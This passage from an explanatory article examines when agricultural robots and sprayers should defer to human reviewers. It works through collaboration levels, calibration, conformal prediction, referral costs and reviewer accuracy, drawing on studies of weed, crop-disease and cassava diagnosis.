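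Two quantities describe such a detector: its sensitivity and the position of its cut-off. In the theory, sensitivity is the ability to tell targets from other objects, measured as the distance between the average evidence from each group. The sensitivity setting on a sprayer moves the cut-off and does not change sensitivity in this sense.

Suppose the evidence that a plant is a weed follows two bell curves of equal width, one for crop plants and one for weeds, with centres two standard deviations apart. A cut-off halfway between the centres catches 84% of the weeds and wrongly marks 16% of the crop plants. Moving the cut-off up to the centre of the weed curve reduces the wrong marks to about 2%, but the detector then catches only half the weeds. A better camera or a more experienced person pushes the curves further apart, which improves both figures.

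The best cut-off depends on how common targets are and how much harm each error does, as in the spraying rule for a machine working alone. The values of the four outcomes affect the cut-off only through a ratio, which is the difference in value between a correct rejection and a false alarm divided by the difference in value between a hit and a miss. Oren and colleagues found that a ratio between weight differences also simplifies the analysis of the whole objective function.

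At the approval and correction levels, the person judges objects after the robot has sorted them. Let *r* be the share of weeds that the robot finds, *a* the share of those finds that the person keeps, and *b* the share of the robot's misses that the person adds. The pair together then find

*r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*.

A person reviewing a robot's marks increases the number of weeds found only by adding more missed weeds than they wrongly remove. Suppose the robot finds 80% of the weeds, and the person keeps 95% of those and finds 60% of the rest. Together they find 88% of the weeds (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6), compared with 80% for the robot alone. But if the person keeps only 80% of the robot's correct marks and finds 40% of its misses, the total falls to 72%, which is worse than the robot alone.

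The same calculation applies to false positives. If the robot wrongly marks 10% of crop plants, and the person keeps a fifth of those marks and wrongly marks 2% of the other crop plants, the pair wrongly mark 3.8%. So the person in the second case could still be worth having when a needless spray is very expensive, even though the pair find fewer weeds.

### When each level is best

Bechar and colleagues computed the objective function for many combinations of these quantities. Marking by a person alone was never the best level in the cases they tested. This is unsurprising in the model, because a robot's suggestion gives the person extra information with little downside, and an ideal person could give a poor suggestion very little weight.

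The best level of human involvement depended on how often targets occurred, how the person's skill compared with the robot's, and which type of error was worse. The autonomous level was best when the robot was better than the person at telling targets from other objects. *Optimal collaboration in human-robot target recognition systems* (Bechar, Edan and Meyer, 2006), which presents an earlier version of the model, adds that the sensitivity of the whole system must never fall below the robot's own.

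The researchers were more cautious about the value of human-robot collaboration in their 2009 paper than in their 2006 paper. In 2006 they claimed that a person and a robot together will always improve on the best performance of a single human detector, while in 2009 they expected this "in general". Even the stronger claim compares the pair only with a person. It doesn't establish whether adding a person improves on the robot alone, which matters more to a farmer who has already bought an automatic sprayer.

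Oren and colleagues found two broad types of task, those that need a system with few false alarms and those that need one that detects every target. Spraying a mild herbicide against resistant pigweed in a tolerant crop belongs to the second type, while spraying a product that kills the crop on contact is closer to the first. Oren and colleagues also found that the time a person takes to decide strongly influences the result.

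### What the person's time costs

A worked example shows why decision time matters so much. Suppose a person working alone looks at all 1,000 objects and makes no mistakes. They take 5 seconds to decide on an object and 2 seconds to mark one. Each hit earns 50 points, correct rejections earn nothing, and the only deduction is 2,000 points per hour of work.

| | 1 object in 10 is a target | 1 object in 2 is a target |
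|---|---|---|
| Deciding on 1,000 objects | 5,000 seconds | 5,000 seconds |
| Marking the targets | 200 seconds | 1,000 seconds |
| Cost of the time | 2,889 points | 3,333 points |
| Value of the hits | 5,000 points | 25,000 points |
| Value left over | 2,111 points | 21,667 points |

The cost of the person's time is almost the same in both columns because most of that time is spent looking. It equals 58% of the value of the hits when targets are rare, but only 13% when half of the objects are targets.

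The person now works with a robot that finds 80% of the targets and wrongly marks 10% of the other objects (both rates are made up for illustration). The person still looks at everything and corrects every error, so the approval and correction levels produce the same marks and differ only in the number of clicks.

With 100 targets, the robot finds 80, misses 20 and raises 90 false alarms. At the approval level, the person approves 80 suggestions and adds the 20 missed targets, which takes 100 clicks. At the correction level, the person cancels 90 marks and adds the same 20 targets, which takes 110. With 500 targets, the robot finds 400, misses 100 and raises 50 false alarms. Approval then takes 500 clicks and correction takes 150, a difference of 700 seconds or 389 points. Correction takes fewer clicks when most of the robot's marks are right, which here depends on how weedy the field is,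 even though the robot's hit and false-alarm rates stay the same.

Approval takes the same number of clicks as manual marking in this example. The robot's suggestions are therefore useful only if they make the person faster or more accurate, as they did with melons.

In this example, the robot does better with a person correcting it than alone, even if its errors carry no penalty beyond the lost hits. In the field with 500 targets, the robot alone scores 20,000 points for its hits, before deductions for its errors. With a person, the pair score 25,000 points and lose 2,944 for time, which leaves 22,056.

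In the field with 100 targets, the robot earns 4,000 points alone, while the robot and person together earn only 2,111 at the approval level after a deduction for the person's time. Adding the person is worthwhile only if the penalties for the robot's 20 misses and 90 false alarms total more than 1,889 points, an average of about 17 per error. If the person needed 2 seconds per decision instead of 5, that threshold would fall to 222 points, or about 2 per error.

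The person could instead review only the objects that the robot has marked. With 100 targets, this reduces the number of decisions from 1,000 to 170 and the time penalty from 2,889 points to 561. But the 20 weeds that the robot missed stay missed, since nobody looks at the plants it passed over. The person can only remove the 90 false alarms, which is worth the time only if the penalty for each is more than about 6 points.

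These point values make one hit worth 90 seconds of paid time. At $40 an hour, a hit is worth $1 and a five-second decision costs between five and six cents. A dollar is a plausible value for a melon but a lot for an ordinary weed, though perhaps too little for a resistant amaranth plant about to set seed in a clean field. The herbicide in the Keiser trials cost about one cent per square metre, so having a person check each plant just to save herbicide would cost several times as much as spraying the spot needlessly.

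Checking each plant therefore makes most sense where errors are expensive and there are few plants. In a large field of cheap, tolerant crop, a person may save more by choosing a better setting before the pass, since that one decision applies to every plant.

### A sprayer with a remote operator

Berenstein and Edan (2017), in *Human-robot collaborative site-specific sprayer*, extended the question from still images to a robot that drove and sprayed. A remote operator worked with the robot to detect and spray targets, because crop complexity limits automatic detection. Their experiment tested whether the parts of the system worked together.

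Berenstein and Edan's collaborative system cut the amount of sprayed material by 50%. Much of that saving probably came from spraying only selected spots, which an autonomous spot sprayer would also do, so it is a poor measure of what the person contributed. They also considered true and false positive rates, and concluded that it is feasible for a person and a robot to share the task of spraying specific targets. For a farmer deciding whether to pay an operator, the important comparison is how many weeds the same robot hits, how often it sprays needlessly and how long it takes, with and without the operator.

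If a person overlooks some of the robot's marks, the defaults suggest that correction would keep more of the robot's hits, because its marks stand unless someone cancels them. Approval would let through fewer false alarms, since a mark counts only if someone accepts it. These differences could disappear if the person is very attentive.

Driving speed limits how much an operator can check during the pass. In the worked example, a person needs five seconds to make a decision. A robot moving at 0.2 metres per second would cover one metre in that time, while a sprayer moving at 5 metres per second would cover 25 metres.

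Slowing the machine would give the person more time but raise the cost per hectare. Correcting the marks on a prescription map before spraying avoids this tradeoff, provided the map matches the field closely enough for the nozzles to hit individual plants.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the four-level comparison on a commercial sprayer. *Human–robot collaboration in agricultural robots* (Edan, 2019) still described such collaboration as initial work. The closest recent comparison is a simulation, *Human vs. Teleoperated Robots in Vineyard Management*, which compares a person on foot with a remotely operated ground robot rather than testing the four levels. The person finished a disease-treatment task and a survey task 43–48% faster, mainly because the person walked at 1.4 metres per second and the robot drove at 0.9. When both moved at the same speed, the gap shrank to 9–12%.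 The other parameters, including the operator's delay and the share of hidden targets missed, each changed the result by less than 4 percentage points.

This is compatible with the finding that human decision time strongly influences performance, because the two studies measure different things. The simulated robot handled clearly visible targets alone, so the operator's delay affected only the difficult ones. The simulation also scored completion time, whereas the objective function assigns a value to each hit and error. A slow operator who catches a heavily penalized miss can improve the objective function's score while increasing completion time.

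Simulations comparing a robot with a person can be biased towards the robot if they let it remember where each target was but give the person no GPS or flagging tape, or if they compare the robot's top speed with a person's comfortable walking pace. In this simulation, the researchers gave both the same information and an equally efficient route. They conclude that the case for remote operation should rest on factors such as labour shortages, endurance and keeping people away from hazards, since the robot is slower.

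### Changing the level during a job

Weeds often grow in patches, so the best level of human involvement at the edge of a field may be wrong in the middle. Tkach, Bechar and Edan (2011), in *Switching Between Collaboration Levels in a Human–Robot Target Recognition System*, designed a controller that changes the level during the work. An earlier conference paper, *Algorithms for dynamic switching of collaborative human-robot system in target recognition tasks* (2009), presents algorithms for this switching.

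The controller uses current estimates of the person's and robot's performance, the task and the environment to calculate the value of the current level and of the best available level. It compares the two, then subtracts a penalty for the time the system needs to respond and another for switching sooner than a chosen interval. Without these penalties, the controller could switch back and forth over tiny differences and leave the person unsure of what to do.

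The earlier example shows how the penalties work. Suppose the person needs a minute to adjust to each new level. When the robot enters the dense patch, changing from approval to correction saves 700 seconds per 1,000 objects, so the change is clearly worthwhile. When the robot returns to the sparse area, changing back to approval saves only 20 seconds per 1,000 objects, so it saves time overall only if the area contains more than 3,000 objects. On a short stretch, the person should stay with correction, even though approval would need slightly fewer clicks.

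Tkach and colleagues tested the algorithms in 200 simulations for each pattern of target frequency, using human performance values from a melon-detection experiment. Switching improved performance by more than 90% in some cases but did not help in others. An algorithm can also settle on a level of human involvement that performs better than the levels closest to it but is not the best overall.

The controller's task would be harder in a field than in a simulation. It would need an estimate of how common weeds are that does not depend entirely on the robot's own detections. Otherwise, it might reduce the person's role just where the robot was missing the most weeds. The estimate would be better if a person occasionally checked images the robot had passed as clean, but this would take some time.

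Switching also changes what happens when the person does nothing about a suggestion, because the sprayer skips the target at the approval level but sprays it at the correction level. Someone who overlooks the change could let through a long run of false positives while believing that nothing would be sprayed without approval. A sprayer that switches levels would need to make the current default very obvious, and might need to pause spraying briefly after each change.

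Tkach, Edan and Nof's *A framework for automatic multi-agents collaboration in target recognition tasks* extends the idea to several people and sensors with different skills. On a farm, for example, a difficult disease image could go to an agronomist while a less specialised operator handles ordinary weeds.

The level of autonomy can also change more slowly, with the farmer's experience instead of the density of targets. *A Variable Autonomy approach for an Automated Weeding Platform* (Moraru, Zhivkov and colleagues, 2023) proposes this for ARWAC, a robot that cuts blackgrass, a grass weed, out of cereal fields. A drone photographs the field, and software maps where blackgrass is likely to grow. At the first level, the farmer writes the robot's plan action by action. After using the robot on a representative number of fields, the farmer moves to a second level, where the robot proposes a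 plan and the farmer can challenge it by asking why it chose one action over another. At the third level, the robot makes a plan and carries it out without human approval.

Here the farmer reviews a plan for the whole field. This takes far less time than approving each plant, but it will rarely catch a cereal plant that the robot mistakes for blackgrass. Such a mistake could be expensive. Moraru and colleagues warn that a misplaced weeding tool can do far more damage than precision spot spraying.

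Moraru and colleagues proposed these levels before testing them with farmers. They want users to learn where the robot succeeds and where it fails, which takes more than growing comfortable with it. A farmer could gain confidence on several fields where blackgrass was easy to see, then give the robot full control in one where it was hard to see. Counting the missed weeds and damaged crop plants after each job would give the farmer a firmer reason to move up or down a level.

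## When should the machine stop and ask a person?

A collaboration level applies to every plant in a stretch of field, but some plants are much harder to classify than others. With deferral, the software handles each case it can classify reliably and refers the rest to a person. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* (2026) traces the idea to C. K. Chow, who analysed how a classifier's errors fall as it rejects more cases instead of labelling them.

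Deferring to a person works only when there is time for an answer. A boom sprayer that fires a fifth of a second after detecting a weed cannot wait for one, so deferral suits advisory apps, weed maps made before spraying, and robots slow enough to stop.

### From score to default

Suppose a drone photographs a soybean field in the evening and a sprayer is due the next morning. Software finds the green patches between the rows and gives each a "weed" score. Calibration then turns the score into a probability, so that about 20 of every 100 patches marked 0.2 are weeds. Patches with a high probability go onto the prescription map, those with a low probability stay off it, and those in the referral band between them join a queue. The farmer or an agronomist decides whether to spray each queued patch, leave it or go and look at it. If nobody has decided by the time the sprayer sets out, a default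 applies, which somebody has to choose beforehand.

A service already in use can lack most of these steps. *Configurable Multi-Stage Vision Pipeline for Crop Disease and Pest Diagnosis* (Ganesh, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2026) examines about 1.16 million photographs of ailing crops that smallholder farmers in Ethiopia, India, Kenya and Nigeria sent to FarmerChat, an advice service from the development organisation Digital Green. Plantix supplies FarmerChat's diagnoses and grades each one only as unlikely, likely or very likely. Without a number, Digital Green cannot set a band or check calibration, and the service has no way to pass a weak diagnosis to a person. An automatic quality check also rejected 46.8% of the photographs it judged, and most of the rejected photographs never reached diagnosis. Ganesh and colleagues propose a replacement with adjustable cut-offs at every stage.

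### Which cases are worth a review?

Return to the field where a needless spray costs 1 and a miss costs 9. A machine working alone should spray above a probability of 0.1, the threshold *F*/(*F* + *M*). Now suppose a person can review a patch at a cost of 0.3 and never makes a mistake. For a patch with weed probability *p*, leaving it has an expected cost of 9*p*, spraying it costs 1 − *p*, and review costs 0.3. Review is the cheapest choice when both of these hold:

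0.3 < 9*p*, so *p* > 0.033

0.3 < 1 − *p*, so *p* < 0.70.

Real reviewers make mistakes. If the reviewer mistakes 10% of weeds for crop plants and 10% of crop plants for weeds, a review costs 0.3 + 0.1 × 9*p* + 0.1 × (1 − *p*), or 0.4 + 0.8*p*. Review then costs less than either alternative only when *p* is between 0.049 and 0.33, a narrower band than before.

| Reviewer's error rate, either way | Refer when the weed probability is |
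|---|---|
| 0% | 0.033 to 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.049 to 0.33 |
| 20% | 0.068 to 0.19 |
| 33% | never |

The upper limit falls much faster than the lower one because a reviewer's worst mistake is to dismiss a real weed, and there are more real weeds near the top of the band. For a patch with a weed probability of 0.5, spraying without asking has an expected cost of 0.5. A perfect reviewer lowers that to 0.3, but one who errs 10% of the time raises it to 0.8. The software's uncertainty is the same in both cases, so only the reviewer's skill determines whether a referral helps. *MPD²-Router* (2026), a study of glaucoma screening, also tests whether the person receiving the case is likely to improve the outcome.

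The cost of 0.3 also depends on how much ground one decision covers. If a reviewer earns $40 an hour and herbicide costs what it did in the Keiser trial, checking a single plant costs several times as much as the spray it could save. Spraying a patch of 20 square metres uses about 20 cents' worth of herbicide, so a single five-second decision about the patch costs roughly 0.3 times as much as spraying it needlessly.

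The software should group neighbouring uncertain spots before referring them to a person. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), which concerns software that labels every pixel of an image, warns that referring single pixels produces fragmented maps that people may find impractical to review.

### Overconfident scores

The band works only if the probabilities are roughly right. A patch with a true probability of 0.3 belongs in the queue, but if the software gives it 0.95, the sprayer treats it without human review.

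In *Quantifying the reliability gap in cross-domain plant disease classification*, Xiang, Shi and Zhu (2026) trained a classifier on PlantVillage, a collection of single leaves photographed against plain backgrounds, and tested it on PlantDoc, whose pictures come from fields and the internet. Accuracy on the 21 categories that the collections share fell from 99.7% to 32%, but the model's average confidence was still 80%.

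They then applied temperature scaling, a common calibration method that divides the model's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. A constant above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. For example, if the raw outputs for two labels are 4 and 1, the first label gets a probability of 95%. Dividing both outputs by 1.54, the constant that Xiang and colleagues obtained from 199 PlantDoc images, lowers this to 88%. Average confidence on the remaining images fell to 69%, still more than twice the accuracy.

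Referring the images the model was least confident about did little to help. With the least confident fifth withheld, 64% of the remaining answers were wrong. By the reported figures, those referrals would have caught about 23% of the errors, compared with 19% for the same number of images chosen at random. A cut-off meant to hold errors to 15% or less left the model answering 0.3% of the images. The study also tested five pretrained image models and two ensembles, which average the outputs of several models. The best still got more than half of its answers wrong after withholding about a fifth of the images.

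Results on familiar images are very different. *CropCop* (2026) describes a plant-health model with 120 categories. Its developers fixed a cut-off on one set of images and applied it to another from the same source. The model answered about 95% of the cases and got at least 99.6% of those right. The paper proposes no cut-off for use in the field, which is wise given the PlantDoc results. Newer designs have not solved the problem either. *MRC-Net* (Xie, Zhang and Li, 2026) reports 98% accuracy on PlantVillage and 39% on PlantDoc.

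Calibration cannot fix a model whose wrong answers score as high as its right ones, because temperature scaling does not change which label ranks highest. Retraining on local images can help more. *WeedNet* (Shen, Ayanlade and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier for 1,593 weed species that correctly identified only 26% of the plants in one outside collection of seedlings. After fine-tuning on a small number of images from that collection, it identified 91%.

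None of these crop studies sent the withheld images to a person, so their error rates don't depend on how well a reviewer would do. *AgriSense* (2026), a system that combines diagnosis with robots in a virtual greenhouse, likewise measures how errors fall as the model answers fewer cases but implements no rule for withholding treatment. A medical study suggests how much referral can help when low confidence does identify likely errors. In *Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images*, setting aside the most uncertain 10% of cases raised accuracy from 89.7% on all cases to 93.2% on the rest, which means that 10% contained about 41% of all the errors.

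### Sets of labels with a stated error rate

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of plausible labels and fixes how often the set may leave out the true one. To find the cut-off for weeds, a developer takes labelled weed images that the model was not trained on and records the probability the model gives to "weed" for each. Suppose 90% of them score at least 0.15. The software includes "weed" in the set for any new image that scores 0.15 or more, so the set will contain "weed" for about 90% of real weeds. The developer finds a separate cut-off for corn from corn images. An image that passes both cut-offs gets the set "corn or weed", which is a natural case to refer to a person.

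The guarantee holds on average over many images, not for any single image. It holds only if the new images resemble those used to set the cut-offs.

Melki, Bombrun and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Guarantees on Automated Precision Weeding using Conformal Prediction*, tested the method on 510,600 images from 21 European farms. Three of the five authors work for the French company EXXACT Robotics. Each image stood for one spot that a nozzle could treat, and 29% of the spots in the first experiment contained weeds. The underlying classifier found 82% of them. With label sets aimed at 90%, three rules for spraying gave these results:

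| Rule | Weeds sprayed | Spots sprayed | Sprayed spots that held a weed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spray if "weed" is in the set | 90% | 40% | 63% |
| Spray if "weed" is the most plausible label | 76% | 32% | 75% |
| Spray only if "weed" is the sole label | 70% | 25% | 83% |

The system was fully automatic, but the table shows roughly what a reviewer could add. The first rule sprays 40 spots in 100 and the third sprays 25, so 15 spots in 100 have "weed" alongside another label. If a perfect reviewer judged those 15 and the machine sprayed the 25 on its own, together they would still treat 90% of the weeds, and needless sprays would fall from about 15 spots in 100 to about 4. The obstacle is the workload, because if each spot covered a square metre, a hectare would produce 1,500 referrals, which would take about two hours to review at five seconds each.

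Melki and colleagues next applied the same model and cut-offs to ten new farms. The sets included "weed" for 90% of weeds on average, but this ranged from 78% to 94% between farms. Holding that average led to unnecessary spraying on one farm, where the first rule sprayed 69% of the spots although only 24% held weeds. The share of weed images that did not get a single clear label ran from 10% on the easiest farm to 34% on the hardest, so a farmer could not predict the length of the queue from another farm's results.

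The software could refer a set with two labels to a person only when the labels call for different treatments. WeedNet confuses closely related species far more often than unrelated ones, and its accuracy on look-alikes was 60.6%. Shen and colleagues point out that this confusion matters little where the same herbicide controls both plants. It matters for Palmer amaranth and its relative waterhemp, which can resist different herbicides.

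*Smart sensing-enabled risk-aware nitrogen prescriptions via conformal profit bounds for precision agriculture* extends the conformal approach to the recommended fertiliser dose, because a farmer needs to know whether a dose remains acceptable across the plausible outcomes more than they need to know how uncertain the yield forecast is.

### Unfamiliar images and different reviewers

Conformal sets can only contain labels from the model's list. If a new invasive weed arrives, the software can only label it as a species it already covers, and may do so with high confidence. Detectors for unfamiliar inputs add a separate score for how far an image lies from the training images. In its developers' test, WeedNet's detector compared one familiar image with one unfamiliar image and scored the unfamiliar one as farther from the training images about 96% of the time. Shen and colleagues intend the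 detector's warning to send users to an expert, and suggest that repeated warnings from one region could reveal a new invasive species.

Unfamiliar images are harder to detect when they resemble familiar ones. Xiang and colleagues tested their PlantVillage model on 490 leaf pictures from seven categories it had never seen. A confidence cut-off of 0.70 held back 46% of these, but also 38% of the pictures from known categories. Given one unfamiliar and one familiar picture, their best detector ranked the unfamiliar one as stranger 78% of the time. A farmer who relied on this detector would still receive confident diagnoses of diseases the plant does not have.

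Learning to defer addresses who should receive a case. Developers train the system on past answers from both the model and its potential reviewers, so that it refers a case when a particular reviewer is likely to do better than the model. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) points out that this training needs many images labelled by every expert and must be repeated when the experts change. It proposes conformal sets instead. If the set for an image contains two plausible labels, the system sends the image to the expert who is best at telling them apart. On photographs of everyday objects and skin lesions, this method needed up to 91.3% fewer labels from each expert.

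Elaborate routing is of little use to a farm with one agronomist, but it might help a cooperative with a weed specialist, a plant pathologist and several field scouts, especially if the system first excludes anyone who is unavailable, as *MPD²-Router* does. The easiest next step may not involve an expert. *Multi-objective Big Bang Big Crunch framework*, a study of rice diseases, lists photographing the plant again as an option alongside calling an expert and postponing treatment. A second model can also help. *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2026) found that a general-purpose model outperformed a small image classifier by the most, 6.3 percentage points, on the images where the classifier was least confident.

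### More cases than anyone can review

When the queue is too long, a good way to rank cases is to estimate the harm that each review would avoid and divide it by the time the review takes. Putting the most uncertain cases first, meaning those with probabilities nearest to 50%, ignores how much harm an error would cause. The table below shows this calculation of harm avoided per unit of review time for three invented cases, assuming that the reviewer is always right.

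| Case | Probability | Cost of needless spray / miss | Expected cost without review | Review time | Harm avoided per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weed patch A | 0.50 | 1 / 9 | 0.5 (spray) | 5 seconds | 6 |
| Weed patch B | 0.10 | 1 / 9 | 0.9 (either choice) | 5 seconds | 10.8 |
| Possible potato blight | 0.02 | 20 / 800 | 16 (do not spray) | 60 seconds | 16 |

Sorting by uncertainty would put patch A first and the blight last, while sorting by harm avoided would reverse that order. Deadlines also matter, because an answer that arrives after the sprayer has passed prevents no harm.

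If the queue is still too long, the operator can raise the price of a review until the number of referrals fits the time available. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.6 in the earlier example narrows a perfect reviewer's band from 0.033–0.70 to 0.067–0.40. This removes the cases where a review would have helped least.

A band that makes economic sense can still wear a reviewer out. At its lower edge of 0.033, a well-calibrated system refers about 29 harmless patches for every weed. A reviewer who sees only soybean in patch after patch learns that dismissing an alert is nearly always right, and may then dismiss a weed without looking. A narrower band gives up some theoretical savings but may keep the reviewer attentive enough to catch the weeds that remain in it.

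The choice of model can also overload a review queue. In *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts*, one general-purpose model labelled 3.7 times as many cases "critical" as another. The model that Ganesh and colleagues trained for FarmerChat returned a request for a second photograph on 57.5% of 10,335 test images. In a subset where they could check both the crop and the problem it named, it did so in more than half of the cases where both were correct. An agronomist might want the extra picture before recommending a treatment, but a farmer who keeps getting such requests could stop sending photographs.

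Sreeram and Nof (2021), in *Human-In-The-Loop*, simulated reviewer fatigue in a greenhouse where a robot scans plants for disease. In one arrangement, a person handled every scan while on duty. In the other, the robot referred only unclear scans to the person. The simulated person worked more slowly and made more errors as the workload rose, so the first arrangement worked best with the person on duty about 45% of the time. Referring only unclear scans avoided the decline beyond that point and kept costs roughly steady, but at its best it missed 40% of infected plants, compared with about 32% for the first arrangement at its best. The simulation assumed this fatigue, and the missed plants included some that were never scanned. Still, the result is a reason not to judge deferral by how little of a person's time it uses.

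### Checking the confident cases

If the software refers only low-confidence cases to a person, that person never sees its confident errors. On PlantDoc, most errors were confident ones, so a farmer who judged the software by the referred cases would have missed them. Someone therefore has to check a random sample of the cases the software handled without review, including both the patches it sprayed and those it left unsprayed.

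The sample doesn't need to be large. Suppose the farmer checks 300 patches drawn at random from those left off the map and finds no weeds. If 1% of the patches left off the map were weeds, a sample of 300 would contain none only about 5% of the time (0.99^300), so the true share is probably below 1%. At five seconds a patch, the check takes 25 minutes. It may not be enough for a resistant species, since 1% of 50,000 patches is 500 weeds.

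A reviewer checking images on a screen sees the same picture that the software classified, so they cannot find a weed hidden under a leaf. Part of the sample should therefore come from random points in the field that a person visits on foot. Such visits could have exposed the low coverage on the farm where Melki and colleagues' label sets covered only 78% of the weeds. If a scout found 100 weeds and the software had included only 78 of them, the promised 90% coverage would be very hard to believe. The farmer could then lower the cut-off, retrain the model on local images or go back to broadcast spraying in that field.

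The checks are most useful at the start of a season, in a new field and after a software update. They also provide better data for recalibration than the queue does, because a developer who retrains only on referred cases learns how the model performs on scores inside the band but not outside it.

### What a handoff should contain

A reviewer with five seconds needs the evidence and the proposed action on one screen. For a suspected weed, that means:

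- a close picture of the plant and a wider one showing the crop rows around it, with the location and the time of the photograph
- the calibrated probability, the other plausible labels, and any warning that the image is unfamiliar
- the product and dose that would follow from a "yes", and the area they would cover
- the time left to answer, and what will happen if nobody does.

The model that Ganesh and colleagues trained already produces much of the first half in machine-readable form. For one picture of maize, it returned the growth stage, "fall armyworm" as the pest, an estimate that 30% of the visible area was affected, and the symptoms behind the diagnosis, such as ragged holes and pale droppings. It also suggested photographing the inside of the leaf whorl, where a larva with an upside-down Y on its head would confirm the pest. A person can use these details to test the diagnosis,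 which they couldn't do with only a score. The output contains no product, dose or deadline, so an advisory service would have to add them.

The wording of a handoff message can change what the person decides. In an experiment with clinicians, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding the software's prediction partly offset the harm from inaccurate advice. But clinicians who learned that the software had abstained missed significantly more real cases, perhaps because they took the abstention as a hint that there was little to find. Nobody has shown that farmers react the same way, but a message such as "1 in 5 patches like this is a weed, and a miss costs nine times as much as a spray" is less open to that interpretation than "unable to classify".

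### When nobody answers

Some referrals will expire before farmers answer them, because farmers may be driving a tractor, asleep or out of phone signal. Sreeram and Nof suggest a time limit that depends on the task's priority, though they did not test one. The right default action when nobody answers depends on what happens during the wait.

| Case | Do not spray | Spray | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
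| Weed in a crop that tolerates the herbicide | The weed grows and may set seed | Little cost if it was a crop plant | Cheap for slow weeds, expensive for fast ones |
| Fast-spreading disease | The outbreak continues | Wasted treatment if the diagnosis is wrong | The area to treat grows each day |
| Person in view | Lost working time | Possible injury | Safe if the nozzles are shut and the machine has stopped |

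For the weed, the machine can fall back on the threshold it would use alone, but only if a person has already approved the product for the field and the label's conditions hold when it sprays. Otherwise, the patch has to wait. Palmer amaranth grows too fast for a long wait, so the referral should go to a second person well before the deadline.

A disease alert usually concerns a whole block of the field, so a wrong treatment costs far more than one short spray of herbicide. If the leaves are yellow from a lack of nitrogen, a fungicide will not help. But waiting lets a disease spread. If the infected area doubles every three days, it will be eight times as large after an alert has waited nine days for review. Neither automatic spraying nor open-ended waiting is a good default. An unanswered alert could pass to a second adviser after a few hours and then to a third. The farmer could also approve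 a treatment in advance for one named disease if its probability is above a stated level.

When a person is in view, the machine should shut the nozzles and stop before it refers the case to anyone. Suppose spraying someone is 100,000 times as bad as a needless stop. By the formula, the machine should then stop whenever the probability that a person is there exceeds about 0.00001. No one could realistically verify a score at that level, since even a rough check would take some 300,000 cases. The machine should therefore stop at any sign of a person, however weak. It must never treat the lack of a reply as permission to restart, because an operator who does not answer may be the person in front of the boom.

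In all three cases the log should record that the time ran out. If the machine sprays a patch because nobody replied, the decision was made by the software under a rule someone set earlier, and an entry reading "approved" would hide that from anyone who later investigates a damaged crop.

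## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Some reviewers miss the software's mistakes because they are no better than the software at identifying the plant. Others could spot the mistakes but don't look for them. Training or a better-qualified reviewer may make up for a lack of skill. But even an excellent plant pathologist won't catch a bad recommendation if they approve it without reading it.

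### Is the reviewer better than the machine?

An early study compared people with PlantVillage Nuru, a phone app that diagnoses cassava diseases offline. In *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru*, Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues (2020) showed 170 leaf photographs, for 15 seconds each, to the app and to 60 people in Tanzania. Most of the leaves had mosaic disease, brown streak disease or green mite damage. Ten cassava experts had already agreed on the correct answers. The people included extension officers, who advise farmers, and half of each group had been trained in cassava pests and diseases.

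| Who judged the photographs | Correct |
|---|---|
| Trained researchers | 86% |
| Nuru, 2020 version | 65% |
| Trained extension officers | 49% |
| Nuru, 2018 version | 40% |
| Untrained extension officers | 32% |
| Trained farmers | 23% |
| Untrained researchers | 21% |
| Untrained farmers | 12% |

The 86% may overstate how well the trained researchers did, because they worked at the same institute as the experts who produced the answer key. Still, the table suggests that most people likely to use the app in 2020 were worse than the app at reading a photograph.

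Whether a reviewer should overrule the app depends on who is more often right when the two disagree. If their errors were independent, only the app would be right on about 33 leaves in 100, and only the trained officer on about 17. An officer who always overruled the app would therefore lose about twice as many correct diagnoses as they gained. A trained researcher who did the same would gain about 30 correct diagnoses per 100 leaves and lose 9.

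Someone who is poor at judging photographs may still have better information than the app. Brown streak often leaves the upper leaves of a cassava plant looking healthy, while mite damage shows mainly on those leaves. Experts identified brown streak in only 74% of photographs of single leaves from infected plants. Nuru identified 21% of such leaves in the field, but it diagnosed 73% of the plants when someone pointed the phone at six leaves from the top and bottom of each. Farmers may therefore improve the diagnosis more by showing the app more leaves than by questioning its first answer, although extra leaves also increase the chance of a false positive.

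Results for newer tools depend heavily on the plants in the test. Botany One's brief *Plant ID Apps Can Match Expert Botanists at Species Recognition* (2024) reports accuracy of up to 99% in a test of 842 photographs already identified by experts. In autumn 2025, students in a weed science class photographed plants on their campus, many of them weeds, and ran the pictures through six tools. According to Michigan State University Extension's *Plant identification?*, the app PictureThis named 76% of the plants correctly, ChatGPT 54%, and the other four between 28% and 48%. PictureThis correctly named only 36% of grass seedlings and, in the class's 2023 test, 46% of amaranth seedlings. The class had to remove file names and signs from the pictures because the AI chatbots could read the answers from them.

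*Are vision-language models ready to zero-shot replace supervised classification models in agriculture?* (2025) tested whether general-purpose models could name what a picture showed when they were not given a list of options. Gemini-3 Pro, a leading model at the time, got 39% of plant and weed species right, 31% of diseases and 19% of pests and pest damage. Neither this study nor the Michigan class scored agronomists on the same photographs, so a low score for the software does not prove that a person would do better.

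### How often experts are wrong

Citrus greening, a bacterial disease with no cure, can look very much like a shortage of zinc. A grower who mistakes greening for a zinc shortage applies fertiliser while the disease spreads, and one who makes the opposite mistake may cut down an uninfected tree.

In *Deep learning–based visual diagnosis of Huanglongbing and zinc deficiency in citrus leaves*, Thepbandit, Martinez Lacasa and colleagues (2026) asked five plant pathologists to sort scans of 2,500 leaves from Thai orchards as healthy, infected with Huanglongbing (citrus greening), zinc-deficient, or both infected and deficient. Each pathologist had more than ten years of experience with greening. The researchers then compared the pathologists' answers with a laboratory test for the greening bacterium's DNA.

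| How the five experts voted | Leaves | Verdict matched the laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1,090 | 92% |
| 4–1 | 1,214 | 76% |
| 3–2 | 80 | 55% |
| 3–1–1 | 58 | 48% |
| 2–2–1 | 58 | 24% |

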